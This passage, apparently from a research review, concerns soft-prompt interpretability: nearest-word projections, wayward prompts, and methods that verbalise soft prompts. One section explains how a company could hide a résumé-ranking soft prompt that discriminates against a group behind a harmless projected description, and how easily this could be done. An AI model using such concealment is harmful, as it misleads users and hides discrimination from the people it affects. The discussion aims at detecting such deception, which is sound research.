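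But each vector started as the average of the embeddings in its instruction, so "French" was part of it from the beginning. If n embeddings have the same length and are at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each. That gives 0.50 for four tokens and 0.45 for five. "Answer in French", with its full stop, has about four tokens, so the reported similarity is roughly what the vector would have had without training.

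Training may still have contributed, because under the same assumptions "Answer" and "in" would have started out as close as "French". But real embeddings differ in length, and longer ones count for more in the average, so "French" could have been the nearest word from the start. Radevski and colleagues attribute the closeness to the starting point. Listing the nearest words to the untrained averages would show what training added.

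They also trained a vector to combine two instructions, as the word "and" might. It started at zero, and a penalty kept it at right angles to the instruction vectors. Its nearest words had similarities of only 0.09 to 0.10, barely above the 0.08 estimated earlier for the best match to a random direction. The vector still had a large effect. On pairs that included an instruction held out from its training, Qwen3-8B followed both instructions 76.9% of the time with the vector, 66.4% with the ordinary embedding of "and", and 62.1% with neither.

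### What separates the cases

| Soft prompt | Starting point | Vectors | Nearest words after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (Lester and colleagues) | Class labels, then common words | 100 | Labels typically persist |
| Mathematics and programming (*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*) | Random tokens | 256 | Starting token for 84–100% |
| Object detection (*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*) | A space | 1–3 | Usually the space |
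| Arithmetic (same study) | Not stated | 10 | One musical symbol |
| "French" (Radevski and colleagues) | Average of the instruction | 1 | "French" |
| "And" (same study) | Zero | 1 | No meaningful neighbour |

The vectors' starting points explain most of the results in the table. Vectors that started at words usually ended up nearest to the same words, whether or not those words suited the task. The vector that started at zero was not close to any word before or after training. The exception is the labels that Lester and colleagues found after random starts, which are the best reason to think that training can sometimes bring a vector close to a relevant word.

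The amount of training may also matter, because vectors can move further from their starting words when trained for longer. Lester and colleagues trained their soft prompts for 30,000 steps, while the main soft prompts in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* had 200 updates. The models and optimisers differ too much for a direct comparison.

Prompt length has no clear effect in these results, since starting tokens survived in soft prompts of one to three vectors and in those of 256. They might survive more often in long soft prompts, where each vector needs to contribute less. On GPT-OSS, two vectors recovered 51% of the improvement in mathematics, 32 recovered 90% and 256 recovered 93%, so most of the 256 may be nearly redundant. The existing studies vary length together with the model, the task and the starting point. A better test would count the surviving tokens at each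 length while keeping the other three the same.

A third possibility is that some behaviours have no word for a vector to approach. The GPT-OSS soft prompt mainly makes the model question and check its intermediate results, and no single token means that. Two written instructions telling the model to check its work also failed to reproduce the effect. The better one closed 2.1% of the gap, compared with 86.8% for the soft prompt. This is weak evidence that no text could reproduce the effect, because two instructions are a small sample and the model may follow such instructions poorly.

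Even when the vocabulary contains a suitable word, a vector may not end up near it. For example, "and" is in the vocabulary, but the vector that does its job is not close to it. In the object-detection study, when the question left out the object's name, the vectors' nearest image fragments showed the object, while their nearest text tokens stayed close to the starting token. So nearest neighbours can be informative if the right candidates are available, which in this case were image fragments.

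An experiment could separate these explanations by training soft prompts for several tasks from several starting points, including random numbers. Nearest words that recur for one task across different starts, but not for other tasks, would be evidence about that task. Until someone does this, the nearest words to a soft prompt that started at words are best read as mostly a record of those starting words. It is still unknown whether the nearest words reflect the task when training starts from random numbers.

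### A harmless description of a biased prompt

Khashabi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking résumés by merit. Intentionally or not, the soft prompt discriminates against a minority group. To reassure its customers, the company shows them the projection, a harmless description of the task. The customers also try the soft prompt on a few résumés, but none from that group, so they notice nothing wrong.

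They did not train such a soft prompt, but their experiments do support the story's key premise that one text can accompany very different behaviour. The deception is easier than they supposed because starting words tend to persist. The company may not need a penalty to keep the vectors near the description. It could start the soft prompt at the description's embeddings and train it normally, and most of the words would probably survive. An honest company might do the same, so customers couldn't use the projection to tell the two apart. They would learn more by comparing the rankings of résumés that differ only in signs of group membership.

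The scenario was hypothetical in 2021, but *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* proposes libraries of soft prompts that different parties train separately and users combine as needed. Users of such a library can't read the vectors, so they will depend on other people's descriptions of them.

### Searching for prompts that are useful and readable

Waywardness also causes trouble for people who want to use soft prompts to find good text prompts. Khashabi and colleagues consider a search for the soft prompt p that maximises

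P(D | p) × P(proj(p)).

The first factor measures usefulness. It is the probability that the model gives the correct answers in dataset D when it has the soft prompt. The second measures readability and is the probability that a language model assigns to the projected text. Neither depends on whether the text describes the task, so a soft prompt that solves the task and projects onto a fluent sentence about something else scores well on both. Khashabi and colleagues call such solutions "degenerate".

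More data would not necessarily help. The logarithm of the usefulness factor is a sum over all the examples, so with 10,000 examples, an improvement of 0.01 in the average loss adds 100 to the total. The log-probability of a fluent 14-token sentence is perhaps −50 or −60, so with a large dataset, usefulness outweighs fluency in the search. This would favour correct descriptions only if soft prompts near them had a lower loss, and the control experiment on GPT-2 found no consistent advantage in accuracy.

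Khashabi and colleagues extend the argument to searches over word probabilities, in which each position holds a weighted mixture of words. Such a mixture corresponds to a weighted average of embeddings, so the search still takes place among vectors. But these averages all lie within the convex hull of the vocabulary's embeddings, and the experiments did not confine wayward prompts to that region or test whether equally good ones exist inside it.

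They expect the same difficulty when someone uses gradients to search for a meaningful input that makes a question-answering model output "Joe Biden". The search may find vectors that produce the name but whose nearest words are neither fluent nor about Biden. Limiting the candidates helps, for instance by letting the search replace "blue" only with other colours. Another remedy is to measure usefulness with the projected words as the text prompt, instead of the vectors they came from.

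## Other ways to describe a soft prompt in words

Besides reading the nearest words, there are three main ways to describe a soft prompt. A language model can process the prompt and generate a description, researchers can train the prompt to be readable from the start, or they can break it down into concepts that already have descriptions. Generated descriptions have been the most accurate so far, but nobody appears to have tried generating one for a wayward prompt.

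### Reading the frozen model's activations

A verbalisation is a description that a language model generates while processing a soft prompt's vectors. It can be of any length, and it can draw on all the vectors together. InSPEcT, the method introduced in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, gets one from the frozen model itself:

1. Run the model on a soft prompt of n vectors and record the activations, the vectors that the model computes at each position, at one layer (the source layer).
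2. Write a second prompt that lists descriptions of other classification tasks with their class labels, and end it with n placeholder tokens.
3. Run the model on the second prompt. At a chosen target layer, overwrite the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If the activations represent a task, the continuation should describe it.

The researchers tested InSPEcT on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using the same datasets as the waywardness experiments. For each dataset, they trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors and saved copies during training. The best verbalisations included every class label and had a word overlap of 0.8 to 0.9 with a reference description. One for SST-2, the film-review dataset, was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

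The examples in the second prompt already show the model how to word such a sentence, so only the topic and the labels count as evidence. The model could have guessed even those, since sentiment is a very common classification task. But the verbalisations became more accurate as the soft prompts did, and a model that was only guessing would have done as well with a barely trained soft prompt. The published results leave out TREC, where both the soft prompts and the verbalisations were poor.

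In the same study, the researchers also tried to find out which input features a soft prompt makes the model use. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI are associated with a particular label, as "outside" is with implication. When the researchers had the model state which features the labels depend on, these words appeared more often in its answers than with untrained soft prompts, while two comparison groups of words appeared slightly less often.

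The researchers then compared these answers with the model's predictions. If 65% of the pairs containing "outside" are implications and the model labels 70% of them that way, its bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the verbalisation contained the word and averaged about zero when it did not. The difference was highly significant (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹), but the test treats many copies from only ten training runs as if they were independent. Training time could also explain the correlation, because longer training might both bring more of the dataset's words into the answer and make the predictions more biased. Comparing soft prompts at the same stage of training would rule this out. If the result holds, it is useful for cases like the biased résumé prompt, where "ranks résumés" is accurate and the harm lies in how the model ranks them.

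InSPEcT requires no training, but someone has to choose the two layers, and Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most choices produce nonsense. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which makes 1,024 possible pairs, and trying them all took about 25 minutes per dataset on an A100 graphics processor. Their search kept the pair whose output best matched a correct description, but nobody has such a description for a soft prompt of unknown purpose. Choosing the layers using soft prompts whose purpose is known may not solve this. When Kongsomjit and colleagues tried it on a large collection of small classification tasks, InSPEcT's output included none of the correct labels for the held-out tasks.

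### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a model to translate soft prompts into text. They trained thousands of soft prompts of 20 vectors, each on its own dataset, and paired each one with a description of its task. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the soft prompts were made for, to generate the description from the vectors. They trained one translator on 5,500 synthetic classification datasets, each described by a list of five class labels. They trained a second, general translator on a more varied set of 539 tasks and their written instructions, with ten paraphrases of each instruction.

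The table compares the classification translator and InSPEcT on the five datasets from the waywardness experiments, none of which was in the translator's training collection. Recall is the share of the true labels that appear in the verbalisation, and F1 also penalises irrelevant words.

| Dataset | Translator, recall | InSPEcT, recall | Translator, F1 | InSPEcT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
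| SST-5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| AGNews | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Subj | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| SST-2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kongsomjit and colleagues also tested whether the general translator's verbalisations could replace soft prompts on tasks it had not been trained on. For each task, they sampled ten verbalisations, chose the one that worked best on the task's training examples, and used it as a text prompt on new examples. They scored the model's output by its word overlap with the correct output. The verbalisations averaged 0.22 and the soft prompts about 0.7, so the verbalisations achieved 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT.

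However, correct descriptions also score far below the soft prompts. The original task instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, and the translator's score was close to theirs on the held-out tasks. A soft prompt probably also teaches the model the expected format and wording of the answers, which raises a score based on word overlap. The 32% is therefore a poor measure of how much the translator got right.

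Comparing the verbalisations with other text prompts is more informative. About 25% of the translator's verbalisations did at least as well as the correct instruction, and 84% did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, compared with 47% for InSPEcT. Choosing the best of ten verbalisations must have helped the translator, since some texts will suit a task by luck. One could measure how much it helped by giving the translator a soft prompt for a different task and selecting from ten verbalisations in the same way.

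The translator's mistakes are also hard to notice, because it learned from well-written instructions and produces similar ones even when they are wrong. For SST-5, whose texts are film reviews, the general translator produced a fluent instruction to sort sentences into invitations, retweets and information. For a task about whether one event could cause another, it gave the right labels but described the task as judging explanations of plot holes. InSPEcT's incorrect descriptions are often easier to spot because they are visibly broken, such as a fragment of a web address.

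### Asking the model directly

Some methods ask the frozen model about the vectors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) replaces the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a chat) with the soft prompt and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trains an embedding for a made-up word and asks the model for synonyms. It then replaces the made-up word with the model's answer, which is a version of the replacement test.

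A model's answers about a soft prompt can depend heavily on what surrounds it. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* questioned a small model about the soft prompts that made it add or multiply numbers. When the vectors appeared alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When a list of numbers followed them, as in training, it usually named the right operation. It rendered one soft prompt for addition, for example, as a question about the sum of 53 and 93. The study gives examples instead of success rates, but it notes that the model most often misdescribed the soft prompt for one-digit addition, calling it a sequence-completion task, even though that prompt got 96% of sums right.

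For object detection, the same study turned soft prompts into text in two steps. With the soft prompt in place, the model described the objects to be detected in each training image. It then condensed these descriptions into a single instruction, which the researchers tested without the soft prompt. Across 20 datasets, the instruction scored 12.5 out of 100, compared with 10.8 for the class names alone. But when the researchers repeated the whole procedure without the soft prompt, the resulting instruction still scored 12.2.

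Most of the improvement therefore came from having the model describe the training images. The soft prompt made the final instruction better on ten datasets, by an average of 1.9 points, and worse on the other ten, by an average of 1.4. It may have helped on aerial pictures, where the gain was 4.1 points, but each result comes from a single run of a noisy procedure. Without the control, all of the improvement would have seemed to come from information in the soft prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) similarly asks whether the text that verbalisation methods produce conveys anything particular to the model it describes.

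Even on a newer model, the original vectors beat the instructions, although portability is one of the main reasons to want text. The vectors scored higher on 18 of the 20 datasets and averaged 11.6, compared with 9.3 for the instructions.

### Training for readability, and concept labels

Patel and colleagues tried to make the prompt itself readable. If every vector in a prompt is the embedding of a real token, all three of their measures of faithfulness show no difference between the prompt and its nearest words. They therefore restricted training to such prompts and added a reward for readability, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when a language model assigns a text a high probability.

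They first tried the method of Wen and colleagues, which adjusts a vector using gradients computed at its nearest token. On BoolQ it did no better than using no prompt, so they turned to RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train a network that writes text prompts. They tested it on SST-2 with DistilGPT2, a small language model. Adding the readability reward lowered the accuracy of the best prompts from 0.81 to 0.71 at five tokens and from 0.78 to 0.69 at 15 tokens.

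The reward made common words more frequent but did not make the prompts more relevant to the task. One prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" before the change, and one after it was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". Neither has anything to do with film reviews. Because these are text prompts, we can't infer from their loss of accuracy how much a *soft* prompt would lose if it were made readable.

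The example exposes a weakness of the replacement test. "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" passes perfectly, since replacing a text prompt with its own words changes nothing, but a reader can't learn from those words what the model is doing. Trying the text on a different model helps, because a prompt that relies on one model's quirks will probably fail on another. When Kongsomjit and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-4o-mini, the translator's verbalisations scored higher than before, while InSPEcT's fell below the generic prompt.

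Chen, Li and He (2024), in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, approximate a soft prompt by weighted sums of concept vectors, each labelled with a sentence. On SST-2, the approximation reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the original one-vector soft prompt. But they also trained the concept vectors, which may therefore no longer match their labels. They prove that a suitable decomposition always exists, but that is not evidence that the labels are accurate, because the "concepts" could simply be copies of the soft prompt's own vectors. GPT-4o wrote the sentences from the class names, so they would be about the task whatever the soft prompt did.

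### Can words suffice?

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* concludes that what its soft prompt learned is not a message "that can be put into words". The evidence comes from the soft prompt that makes a version of GPT-OSS imitate a teacher, the same model after reinforcement learning in mathematics. The study measures how much of the gap between the two an input closes by

G = 1 − D(T‖A) / D(T‖S),

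where T is the teacher, S is the untouched student and A is the student with the input. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another, averaged over the positions in a response.

| Input to the student | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 86.8% |
| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer version, adding a second method and edge cases | 1.6% |
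| Neutral instruction to read the problem carefully | 1.1% |
| Higher setting for reasoning effort | 0.0% |

The instructions to check the work closed at most one percentage point more of the gap than the neutral one. But the researchers wrote them by hand, while the soft prompt was trained on the teacher's responses, so an automatic search for text prompts on the same data would be a fairer comparison. The measure is also very demanding because it requires the right probabilities at every position, including for habits of wording such as starting a sentence with "But" instead of "So". The study does not report whether the instructions helped the student solve more problems.

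The researchers also wrote their own description of the soft prompt's main effect, which is to make the model check intermediate results. They based it on a comparison of the model's token probabilities with and without the soft prompt. This description may well be correct even though giving the model the same idea as an instruction hardly changes its behavior. So besides passing uninformative descriptions, the replacement test can reject true ones.

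Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machines' concepts. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any such concept, but object that the description could be long, cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas. For soft prompts, the question is then how long the description must be. Any soft prompt can be trivially described by writing out its numbers, but reading all 737,280 numbers in the GPT-OSS soft prompt would not help anyone understand the model.

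How long a description has to be also depends on its purpose. Naming the task takes few words, and most verbalisations attempt nothing more. Explaining how the model solves it is harder. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator can't do this, because the descriptions it was trained on covered only what the task was. They suggest training soft prompts on tasks built from known subtasks and listing the subtasks in the description. This assumes that the model solves the task through those subtasks. If it finds a shortcut instead, the translator would learn from false descriptions.

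An explanation of the GPT-OSS soft prompt would have to cover more than "check your work". When only the response could draw on the soft prompt, 80% of its improvement remained. When the researchers also gave every response token the same average information from it at one layer, the share fell to 28%. The soft prompt evidently contributes different things at different points in a solution. This result comes from one soft prompt and may not be typical.

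### A check with wayward prompts

Researchers could compare these methods directly by giving them a soft prompt that sorts film reviews but projects onto an instruction to sort news. A verbalisation that mentions film reviews would reflect what the soft prompt does, while one that mentions news would be wrong in the same way as the projection. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The main tests of InSPEcT and the translator use soft prompts trained in the ordinary way.

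The existing evidence is mixed. In the object-detection study, when the model was simply asked to describe the vectors, it usually treated them as their nearest token, the space they had started from, which is the same mistake that projection makes. But the arithmetic soft prompts all had the same nearest word, and the model could still distinguish addition from multiplication when numbers followed them. Verbalisation can therefore recover information that projection misses. However, that word was a meaningless musical symbol, and a nearest word that gave an instruction for a different task might mislead the model more.

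The methods may also differ in how easily the nearest words mislead them. Asking the model to repeat its system prompt seems risky, because copying makes it more likely to treat each vector as a word. InSPEcT's result could depend on which layers the activations come from. The pairs that worked best for Kongsomjit and colleagues took activations from layers 22 and 27 of 32, after most of the processing. Activations from early layers may still resemble the nearest words. The translator could have learned to rely on the nearest words if they were informative in its training set. Adding wayward prompts to that set, paired with their true tasks, would make this less likely.

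The check could also be made gradual. Let E(t) be the embeddings of the target text and p̃ the wayward prompt, and consider the soft prompts

p(λ) = (1 − λ) · E(t) + λ · p̃, for λ from 0 to 1.

If a token has the highest dot product with two vectors, it also has the highest with any weighted average of them. So if both ends project onto the target text, every soft prompt in between does too. But the model's behaviour has to change from responding to the news instruction at λ = 0 to sorting film reviews at λ = 1. A faithful description should change at about the same λ as the behaviour.

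Most of the materials are available, since the code for InSPEcT and the weights of the translators are public. The translators were trained on soft prompts of 20 vectors, so the target texts should have 20 tokens. The first step would be to train wayward prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, and it is not yet known whether this is as easy as it is for GPT-2.
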